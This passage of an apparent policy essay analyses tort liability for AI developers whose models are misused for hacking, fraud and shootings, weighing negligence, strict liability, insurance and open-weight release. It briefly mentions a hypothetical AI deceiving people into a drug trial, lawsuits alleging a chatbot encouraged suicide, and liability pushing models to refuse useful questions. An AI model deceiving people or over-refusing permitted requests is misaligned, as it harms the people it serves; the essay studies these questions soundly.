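### Linking the model to the harm

The hospital must first find out which model the hacker used, which may be as hard as it is for a fraud victim. It must then show that the developer's carelessness probably made the difference. Suppose hackers would have broken into 100 hospitals without the model and broke into 130 with it. The model accounts for 30 of the attacks, but nobody knows which ones. For any one hospital, the chance that the model made the difference is 30/130, or 23%. The usual standard of proof is more than 50%, so all 130 hospitals would lose on these figures alone, and the developer would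 pay nothing for the 30 attacks.

More generally, if a model multiplies the number of attacks by r, it causes a share (r − 1)/r of them. That share exceeds half only if r is greater than 2. At r = 3, the developer could instead pay for too much harm. The chance that the model caused the attack is 67% for each of 300 hospitals, so all of them could win, including the 100 that hackers would have attacked anyway.

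Evidence about a particular attack can settle the matter. A transcript in which a novice hacker asks for help with every step would be strong evidence, but the developer could still argue that the hacker would have used another free model, or that a better safeguard would also have failed.

The hacker's choice to commit a crime is a further obstacle to holding the developer liable. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that a later crime releases the defendant from liability only if it was unforeseeable. Developers' public warnings about misuse make it harder for them to claim that they couldn't foresee it. The older Restatement also helps victims, because it says a crime doesn't excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

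Choi thinks developers have a better argument when somebody else has retrained the model and it behaves very differently. OpenAI would struggle to use that argument about gpt-oss, because OpenAI itself retrained the model to see what an attacker could do with it.

### Losses that courts compensate

The patient's family has the stronger claim, because negligence law readily compensates death and physical injury. The hospital's lost income is harder to recover. Courts often reject claims for "pure economic loss", meaning financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or property damage, because such losses can spread almost without limit. Choi notes that a minority of courts allow some of these claims and that data breaches have become a notable exception.

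This rule matters for misuse because fraud victims usually lose only money. Much of what Americans lose to scams would be hard to recover in negligence even if every victim could prove which model the scammer had used. People depicted in fake sexual images have a similar problem, since negligence law compensates emotional harm only in limited circumstances.

A victim who wins a lawsuit against a developer may still not collect the full award from it. Suppose a jury values the harm at $10 million and assigns 10% of the blame to the developer and 90% to the hacker who misused its model. In some states, the developer would pay only its $1 million share, and the victim would have to seek the rest from the hacker. In others, the victim could collect all $10 million from the developer.

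### How open release changes the claim

| Step | Closed provider | Publisher of open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Deals with the user, so a court may ask what it knew | Has no contact with most users, and looks more like a parts supplier |
| Care | Can screen requests, monitor use and ban users | Must take most precautions before release |
| Proof | May have records of the criminal's requests | Has no records of use on other people's machines |
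| Criminal's choice | Foreseeable if the provider has warned about it | Harder to foresee if others have changed the model a lot |
| Type of loss | Same limits | Same limits |
| Payment | Victims can usually identify the company | The original developer may be abroad, and whoever modified the model may be anonymous |

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay an award as large as the harm or if a court can't reach it. Developers that publish their models' weights aren't always judgment-proof. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all done so and could pay very large awards, whereas a small closed provider might go bankrupt.

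Many leading open models come from China, however. A victim may struggle to show that an American court has authority over a Chinese company that only put a file online. A victim who won would still have to collect the money, and Chinese courts have seldom enforced American judgments. Alibaba, which does business in the United States, is easier to sue and collect from than a startup like Moonshot. The victim could also sue an American company that hosted the model, but there would be no host to sue if the hacker ran it at home.

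Every developer is judgment-proof for a large enough disaster, meaning it couldn't pay the full damages. If a pandemic cost $10 trillion, even a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, could pay at most 15% of that.

### Why stricter liability rarely helps

Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products, sometimes even if the sellers were careful. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product.

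The hospital would also have to show that the model was defective. That is easier when a chatbot harms its own user. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes one such case, in which the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, argues that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. But a model that writes good code for a hacker may be working as it does for everyone else, which would make a defect harder to show.

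Courts are also reluctant to hold the maker of a sound component liable for what someone else builds with it. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the risks of every product that might be used with theirs. A developer whose model becomes part of someone else's hacking tool could make the same argument.

Product liability normally requires a commercial sale or distribution as well. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that publishes weights to sell a complementary product has arguably made a commercial distribution, while a release without commercial motives almost certainly falls outside the rule. Nvidia's and Alibaba's releases are therefore more exposed to liability than a university's. The rule also wouldn't cover crimes committed with stolen weights.

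Strict liability, which applies even when the defendant took reasonable care, covers a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a city. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it could conceivably cover frontier AI, because few companies develop it and its risks may be unusually large. But courts usually apply the rule to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them. The latest Restatement also excludes activities in common use, so the rule will fit less well as capable models spread. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants stricter liability for AI, and Ramakrishnan mostly opposes it.

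### Does giving a model away earn immunity?

Open-source programmers have rarely had to pay for harm their code caused. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) attributes this to licence terms, a strong culture of forbearance, and the difficulty of suing anonymous volunteers who sell nothing. Choi compares donated code to donated food and blood. Under traditional common law, a donor's generosity didn't affect liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. A 1996 federal law, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm.

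In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (January 2026) extends the argument to AI. Choi compares the assumption that open release gives developers immunity from liability with charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once shielded charities such as hospitals from negligence suits. Choi accepts that open models can bring large public benefits but argues that their developers should still have to take due care.

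This is a good argument against a special exemption, particularly for companies that release models to make money. But it doesn't remove the other obstacles to a misuse claim. Unlike contaminated food, a misused model harms someone other than its user, and only after a criminal decides to use it. The hospital would still have to prove that releasing the model was careless and that the hacker would have failed without it.

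Others want liability to fall on whoever uses a model or builds an application with it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that liability should attach only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz similarly proposes that courts presume users liable for what they ask a model to produce, except where the developer is clearly responsible, such as when it intentionally designed a product for wrongdoing. The firm says this would make developers more willing to publish open models. It has a financial interest in the startups that would benefit.

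An application builder often knows more than the developer about how customers will use its product, so holding the builder responsible can make sense. But the hospital example has no application builder, and the user is a hacker nobody can find. If the law presumes that the user is liable, the family would probably recover nothing.

### The cases so far

Early chatbot lawsuits were mostly about harm to users. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several suits involving young users, including two who had killed themselves (Law360, *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). The next month, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

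Victims of other people's violence have since filed many more claims. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that the company faced more than 50 such suits by September 2026. In *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, Global News counted 37 claims from a single mass shooting in Canada. So third parties may now have filed most of the suits, although most of the separate incidents still seem to involve harm to users.

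In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account before the attack, but the shooter opened another (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province has also sued OpenAI, alleging that its leaders rejected an internal recommendation to alert the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

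In September OpenAI argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases. On 7 December it argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police. People generally don't have to prevent crimes by others, but a psychotherapist may have to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI said it had no such "special duty" and that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. Days earlier, a judge had refused to keep the shooter's conversations entirely sealed. If the shooter had run an open model on their own computer, its developer would have had no conversations to disclose or account to report.

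OpenAI makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked free speech, but the widow suing the company replies that the First Amendment doesn't protect its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many claims over users' posts, may not help AI developers much. Choi notes serious doubts about whether it covers text that the AI system produces itself.

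In April 2026 a judge let another federal suit, over a murder-suicide, continue. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the ruling was about overlap with state proceedings. It didn't decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

In another case, the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January 2026 over sexual images that people had made with Grok. But all these cases involve closed services that kept a connection with their users, and none tests whether a developer must pay for fraud or hacking by someone who downloaded its model.

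### New laws in America and Europe

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. State authorities can seek penalties, capped at $1 million per violation under SB 53, but neither law gives crime victims a new right to sue. A victim might still use a company's published safety plan as evidence if the company failed to follow it.

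Another California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. It doesn't stop a developer from blaming a human criminal. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal rules similar to product liability.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) had reported on a draft. An executive order can't abolish ordinary state negligence law, but Congress could override it for AI developers, so the outcome of any federal bill matters more to victims than the order does.

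The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes it easier for victims to obtain evidence. Victims have to prove a defect but not carelessness, and courts may find it hard to call a model defective on the grounds that a criminal misused it. If a model is defective, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce its maker's liability. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not a fraud victim's purely financial loss.

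The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for the software's defects. It is less clear how this exemption applies to Alibaba or Nvidia, because they give away model weights to sell something else. Courts may also have to decide whether weights with a restrictive licence count as open-source software.

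The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped victims prove that a careless company caused their harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after governments and legislators failed to agree, so negligence claims in Europe still depend largely on national law.

### Contracts and insurance

Developers also use contracts to limit what they pay. Hyperdimensional explains that software companies usually supply their products "as is" and disclaim liability in terms that customers can't negotiate. OpenAI's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, and common open-source licences contain broad disclaimers. These terms can weaken a customer's claim, but they don't bind a third party, such as a hospital, that never agreed to them.

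An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. Large developers often indemnify business customers against copyright claims, and cloud companies routinely indemnify low-risk uses. For misuse, the customer often indemnifies the developer instead. OpenAI's business terms, for example, require customers to cover certain claims from applications they build. This moves the cost to the application builder, as Ng would prefer, but only if the builder has enough money to pay.

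Insurance may not cover harm from misuse. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm involving generative AI. An application builder whose insurer adopts them could be unable to pay damages, which would give victims more reason to sue the model's developer instead.

Leading developers have limited insurance too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although some of its sources put the figure lower. If the 37 Tumbler Ridge claims cost an average of $10 million each, the total would be $370 million, and OpenAI would have to pay the amount above its insurance limit itself.

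### What developers can expect to pay

The share of misuse harm that a developer pays for is roughly the product of four fractions: how much of the loss the law compensates, how often victims trace the model and sue, how often they win or settle, and how much of the award the developer pays. The following figures are invented because nobody has measured these fractions.

| Type of misuse | Loss covered | Victims who sue | Success rate | Developer's part | Share of harm paid |
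| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud with a closed model | 10% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Hacking with open weights | 30% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 0.08% |
| Shooting by a user the provider had flagged | 90% | 90% | 30% | 50% | 12% |

For fraud and hacking, the share of the harm that the developer pays for is close to zero under almost any plausible assumptions. If victims of fraud sued four times as often, the developer would still pay for only 0.2% of the harm. In the safeguards example from the previous section, a developer that had to pay for 1% of the harm spent nothing on prevention. In such cases, the threat of bad publicity probably matters more than the threat of damages.

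The figure for shootings is much less certain. It falls to zero if judges find that providers have no duty to act on what they know about a user, and rises to 24% if victims can collect the whole award from the developer. Settlements and legal fees add to the cost even if no court finds a developer liable. These costs fall mainly on closed providers.

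## Would stronger liability correct access decisions?

Under present law, a developer pays for almost none of the harm from fraud and hacking that its models assist. A legislature could impose strict liability, which would make the developer pay for the harm its model caused even if it had been careful. That would discourage harmful releases, but it would also discourage releases that mostly benefit people who don't pay the developer. Under any liability rule, a developer also can't pay more than it owns, even if the harm is greater.

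### The case for paying for all harm

The standard economic argument for strict liability concerns how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) uses taxi drivers as an example. Suppose a ride costs 10 to provide and causes 2 of accident harm on average, even when the driver is careful. Under negligence, a careful driver never pays for accidents, so competition brings the fare down to 10. A passenger who values the ride at 11 takes it, although its full cost is 12. Under strict liability, the fare rises to 12 and that passenger doesn't take the ride.

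An AI developer can increase its activity by releasing models to more customers, with fewer restrictions or as open weights, just as a driver can by driving more. Even if the developer tests a model thoroughly, publishing it could leave a large risk that no known safeguard removes.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects negligence law to miss this kind of risk. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding. They don't ask whether the trip was worth the danger, or why the driver chose a heavy SUV. Weil thinks courts will similarly ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built or released the model. Strangers also need legal protection more than customers do, because a customer harmed by a product can switch to a competitor.

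An earlier article, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), gives two further reasons to prefer strict liability. Courts wouldn't have to decide what careful AI development involves, and developers would have a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas negligence only requires them to use existing ones.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a product can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. An English judge wrote in a 1951 case that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there at all. These precedents weaken Weil's argument, but the standard in the drug case is hard to meet, since a model that helps a few hackers and millions of programmers isn't too harmful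 for anyone to use.

### When the developer keeps only part of the benefit

Suppose a release would earn its developer 100, give other people 200 in benefits the developer can't charge for, and cause expected misuse harm of 150. The release would be worth a net 150 to society. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm and would expect to lose 50, so it would withhold the model. Under negligence, it would keep its 100 if a court would find the release reasonable, so it would release the model.

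Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that the developer must pay all the costs of its activity but receives only some of the benefits. The table shows what happens at other levels of harm.

| Expected harm | Value to society | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts weigh everyone's benefits | Negligence, if courts never question a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 250 | Releases | Releases | Releases |
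| 150 | 150 | Withholds | Releases | Releases |
| 350 | −50 | Withholds | Withholds | Releases |

Strict liability leads to the wrong decision whenever the harm is between 100 and 300. Negligence leads to the right decision at every level of harm, but only if courts can estimate benefits and harms that nobody has measured well. If courts look only at testing and safeguards, as Weil expects, the developer releases even the model that does more harm than good.

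Strict liability would also have mixed effects on the choices in the first section. In case B, where the developer released too much, full liability would cut its payoff from open weights from 120 to −130 and its payoff from the API from 100 to 70. It would then choose the API, which is best for society. In case A, where the developer restricted too much, full liability would cut its payoff from open weights from 70 to 10. It would still choose the API, and the API's payoff advantage over open weights would grow from 30 to 60.

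Strict liability can still work when a provider doesn't capture all the benefit of its service. A taxi passenger who values a ride at 30 and pays 12 will still take it if the fare rises by less than 18 to cover accidents. Competing API providers could likewise add the expected cost of misuse to their prices and keep the customers who value the service at more than the new price. (A provider with market power may already charge too much, as Buchanan pointed out.) A company that gives away weights has no price to raise, so strict liability most discourages the releases from which developers capture the least benefit.

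Charging the developer for only part of the harm could avoid this in principle. The developer in the example captures a third of the benefits, 100 of 300. If it also paid for a third of the harm, it would release the model only when the harm was below 300, the right threshold. But a court would have to estimate the developer's share of the benefits separately for each release, and the developer would have only a third of the proper incentive to improve its safeguards.

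Weil argues that strict liability would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That is true only of benefits the developer receives. Weil also expects the rewards of AI to remain large enough to attract investment after developers pay for the risks. This is plausible for a company with Anthropic's margins, but much less so for a startup that publishes its best model.

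### Subsidies and individual refusals

Supporters of strict liability would reward the benefits separately. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) recommends combining strict liability with subsidies when an activity benefits others. If the government paid the developer in the example 200, the developer's payoff would be 150, which equals the release's value to society. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such support for AI.

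The government would need to know what the benefits were worth, which is hard for a technology with so many uses. Ramakrishnan also points out that even a generous subsidy wouldn't change how a model responds to particular requests.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a piece of security code. The code is worth $50 to each of them, and the developer earns 5 cents per answer, but one person uses the code to cause $10,000 of harm. If the model answers everyone, users gain $50,000 and victims lose $10,000. Under strict liability, the developer would earn $50 and pay $10,000, so it would train the model to refuse. A general research grant wouldn't change that, because the developer would receive the grant whether or not the model answered.

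Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer were liable whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would have reason to make the model unhelpful to everyone else who asked. It might also avoid consumer chatbots and sell to businesses instead, whose users are less likely to harm themselves.

Competition would prevent some excessive refusals. A security company that kept getting useless answers might cancel a large contract, which would cost the developer far more than 5 cents. But a patient who got a vague answer about medicine might not notice that anything was missing. A government could instead pay for each useful answer, but officials would have to set prices for answers about code, medicines and every other subject.

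A negligence rule can also lead to unnecessary refusals of access, because juries make mistakes and even defendants who win have to pay lawyers. Ramakrishnan claims that judges can limit this problem by dismissing weak cases early, which would be harder if liability didn't depend on carelessness.

### What happened with vaccines and implants

Vaccines, like useful AI models, benefit people who never pay for them, since a vaccinated child is less likely to infect others. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines, especially the one for whooping cough, led several American manufacturers to leave the market. Congress responded in 1986 by requiring most injured people to claim first from a no-fault compensation fund. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund.

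The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan cites, credits this protection with reviving the market, encouraging research and partly stabilising prices. The case supports the worry about uncaptured benefits, but other changes, such as advances in biotechnology and higher prices for new vaccines, could explain part of the recovery. American regulators also test a vaccine's safety claims before anyone can sell it. Shielding AI developers from lawsuits without a similar check would leave victims with much less protection.

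Companies that supply materials for medical implants are in a position closer to that of a model developer. DuPont supplied the polymer for a jaw implant that failed in many patients. The implant's maker went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants, whose makers depended on these suppliers, fell sharply compared with patenting of other medical devices. They found no significant fall in the suppliers' own polymer patents.

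An AI developer that was liable for every use of its model might cut off access for hospitals or security firms while continuing its own research.

More liability doesn't always reduce innovation. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that among American manufacturers, low and moderate liability costs went with more product innovation, and only very high costs went with less. AI developers currently pay so little for misuse that they could probably pay somewhat more without reducing innovation. But the study covered injuries caused by a product's design, not by criminals misusing it.

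### Drawing a line around dangerous capabilities

A compromise is to keep negligence for ordinary misuse and apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. A developer would then pay if its model helped someone design a new pathogen, however careful it had been, but not merely because the model helped someone send emails faster. In Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview, Weil says courts could do this by extending the existing strict liability rule for activities such as blasting. But Weil expects judges to find it strange to treat a kind of software development like dynamite, so legislation may be more realistic.

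Somebody would still have to decide which capabilities count. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack a power grid by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code and one that can find flaws in simple code. These models differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause. A court that sorted them by likely harm would be judging risk as it does in a negligence case, but without considering the benefits.

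The right classification would also change over time. Publishing an automated hacking tool may be reckless when few people have one. Once attackers everywhere have similar tools, publishing a better one may help defenders more than attackers. Under strict liability, the developer would still pay for attacks made with the tool and get no credit for attacks that defenders used it to prevent.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, tries to clarify the boundary with numerical thresholds in a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and capable of causing catastrophe. Strict liability would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure,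 in one event or over any 12 months.

This avoids classifying every skill a model might have. But "significant disruption" is vague, and a developer may not know until the end of a year whether several smaller attacks have together crossed a threshold. A company could also train an efficient but dangerous model with slightly less computing power than the bill specifies. Ordinary fraud would remain under existing law.

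A developer that published weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified copies. The rule would exempt startups that modify or deploy the model. This exemption protects small companies but puts more of the cost on the original publisher. Five years is also much longer than the few months open models take to catch up with closed ones. By the third year, withholding the model might not have prevented any harm, yet its publisher could still face a claim if an attacker used it.

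### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. A $30 million precaution would remove the risk, for a net gain to society of $70 million. But a developer with $1 billion to lose expects to pay only $10 million under strict liability, so it doesn't buy the precaution. It would do so only if it had more than $3 billion to lose.

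Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can lose no more than its assets, so it disregards any part of a court award that exceeds them. It therefore takes too little care and may do things it shouldn't do at all. The developer in the example would make this release for a profit of $15 million, although the expected harm is $100 million.

Shavell found that negligence often works better than strict liability in this situation. Suppose the $30 million precaution only reduces the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%, and the developer has $3.5 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $35 million without the precaution and $37 million with it ($30 million for the precaution and $7 million in expected damages), so it skips the precaution. Under negligence, it can avoid liability by spending the $30 million, so it buys the precaution.

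Ramakrishnan uses a larger example to make the same argument. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds up the costs, in millions of dollars.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Society's expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
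| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer chooses that one instead, because spending 50 and owing nothing is better than an expected total of 60 with the basic programme. Ramakrishnan also says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme, but on these figures the incentive is far too weak. Moving from the basic programme to the comprehensive one would gain society 1,610, but it costs the developer another 190 and saves it at most 50 in expected damages.

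Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large AI developer might limit its liability by releasing a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts could make the parent company pay.

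A company that has already caused a disaster may become more dangerous while it waits for the verdict. If it expects to lose everything, a reckless new release might save it, and a failed release would not add to its losses.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. Weil would add punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an enormous one.

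In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million.

The same method could work for the developer with $1 billion. Suppose its model has a 20% chance of causing a small incident that reveals the danger, and the $30 million precaution would also prevent that incident. A $500 million award after such an incident would add $100 million to the developer's expected costs if it skipped the precaution, so the developer would buy it.

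That award is five times the expected catastrophic harm, because the developer pays it only one time in five. Weil's $2 billion would be enough only if a near miss were certain. If the chance were 10%, the award would have to be $20 billion, which would bankrupt most small developers. Near-miss damages therefore work best when the developer is rich and warning incidents are common, and Weil accepts that they work poorly when small incidents are unlikely.

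Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Estimating it at 0.02% instead of 0.2% would reduce Weil's award from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates before anyone has seen the system fail. Current American law is another obstacle because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award many times the victim's actual loss.

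Open weights make it harder to base liability on near misses, because victims can rarely trace an incident to a particular model. If many incidents did come to light, courts in different states might each make the developer pay damages for the same catastrophic risk. A small open-weight developer could then go bankrupt after its first case, and large ones might stop releasing weights.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

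A government could instead require a developer to buy insurance before release. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, and would bar a release if the developer could neither buy enough insurance nor raise the money to cover the risk. In the example, insurance for the full $10 billion would cost about $100 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it. The developer would therefore spend $30 million on the precaution to save about $100 million on insurance.

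Compulsory liability insurance encourages a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, showed that insurance can otherwise make people less careful. If the premium is $100 million with or without the precaution, taking it saves the developer nothing. An uninsured developer might have spent $5 million on a precaution to protect its own $1 billion.

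Evidence from other industries is mixed. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examines what happened after Texas required oil and gas producers to insure, which made it harder for them to avoid clean-up costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially. They also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. But *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that car insurance led to more deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care.

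An insurer can inspect an oil well more easily than it can watch someone drive, and AI falls somewhere between the two. An insurer could check whether a developer runs misuse classifiers or has hired outside testers, but it would struggle to judge whether these measures would stop attacks that nobody has tried. Even OpenAI has only limited cover, so requiring $10 billion of cover might prevent the release.

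Small developers would have the most trouble paying for insurance. A startup might be unable to raise a $100 million premium before it had any customers, even if its model would bring society $300 million in benefits against $100 million in expected harm. A company publishing weights would also need a policy that lasted as long as people could misuse the copies, whereas an API provider's insurer could refuse to renew after a year or demand that the provider block a dangerous use. Nvidia could pay for open-weight insurance from its chip sales, but a university couldn't.

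The United States dealt with uninsurable nuclear accidents through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor operators to carry insurance and caps what they owe. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think AI developers might accept strict safety standards in return for a similar cap. Weil opposes such a cap because the public would bear the worst losses, and because regulators don't know how to make an advanced AI system safe, as they do with reactors. A cap makes insurance easier to buy, but it also removes the developer's financial reason to prevent harm beyond the capped amount.

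A minimum-asset rule would let only developers with enough money release dangerous models. If the minimum in the example were $10 billion, any developer that met it would have a reason to buy the $30 million precaution. But the rule would also exclude the startup whose model was worth $300 million, even if it was willing to pay for the expected harm. Shavell therefore concluded that the best minimum is lower than the largest possible loss.

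That conclusion assumes that people can make an accident less likely but can't change how bad it would be. Kim and Koh found in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (2019) that when people can affect the size of the harm instead, banning judgment-proof people from the activity may be best. AI developers can affect both the likelihood and the size of the harm, since limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model at the same time. A ban on poorer developers would also leave the market to a few rich companies, which have their own reasons to restrict access.

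### Liability and what developers want to know

Liability can discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. A developer that tests whether its model can help a novice make a weapon may produce evidence for a future plaintiff. If the test finds a problem and the developer releases the model anyway, a jury may also award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this problem especially serious for AI because the companies that create the risks have so much of the expertise needed to discover them.

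Strict liability would remove one reason for developers to stay ignorant of their models' risks, because victims would no longer need internal documents to prove carelessness. But those documents could still lead to punitive damages. Evidence that a model caused the harm would also weaken the developer's case more, since victims would have to prove little else.

Liability can make a riskier form of release cheaper for the developer if the harm is harder to trace. Suppose API access would cause harm of 50 and victims could trace 60% of it to the developer, while open weights would cause harm of 100 and victims could trace only 5%. Under strict liability, the developer would pay 30 for the API and 5 for open weights. Under negligence, it might pay nothing for a carefully monitored API and 5 for open weights if a court found the release careless. Negligence makes the safer choice cheaper in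 this example, but a difference of 5 wouldn't deter a company that expected to earn 20 more from releasing the weights.

Kierans and colleagues argue that good records protect responsible companies. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security and found that thorough documentation could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This would help an AI developer whose records showed it had acted on warnings. But a developer might still regret running tests that revealed a danger it couldn't fix.

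Hospitals provide some evidence that disclosing errors needn't lead to more claims. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010) that the rate of new claims fell by more than a third, although they couldn't be sure that the programme was responsible. But hospital patients usually know who treated them. A fraud victim may not know which model the criminal used, so a developer that discloses its role may prompt a lawsuit that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

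Aviation regulators have dealt with the problem by protecting people who report their mistakes. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report safety incidents confidentially to NASA, and those who do can often avoid penalties for unintentional violations. Weil's near-miss damages would give AI developers the opposite incentive, because reporting a small incident could cost them billions of dollars.

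Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate and disclose harm or to hire independent evaluators. Directors could have to pay personally in some catastrophes. These penalties would make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of harm, but most would apply only after a victim had won a case, so they would do little about harm that nobody could trace.

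Safety rules don't depend on a victim's ability to sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it is likely to be sued, and how much each system costs to run. AI developers usually know more than officials do, which favours liability. But they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe and are rarely sued over untraceable misuse, which favours rules that apply before release. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they have.

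## When a company restricts a model and cites safety, can outsiders tell why?

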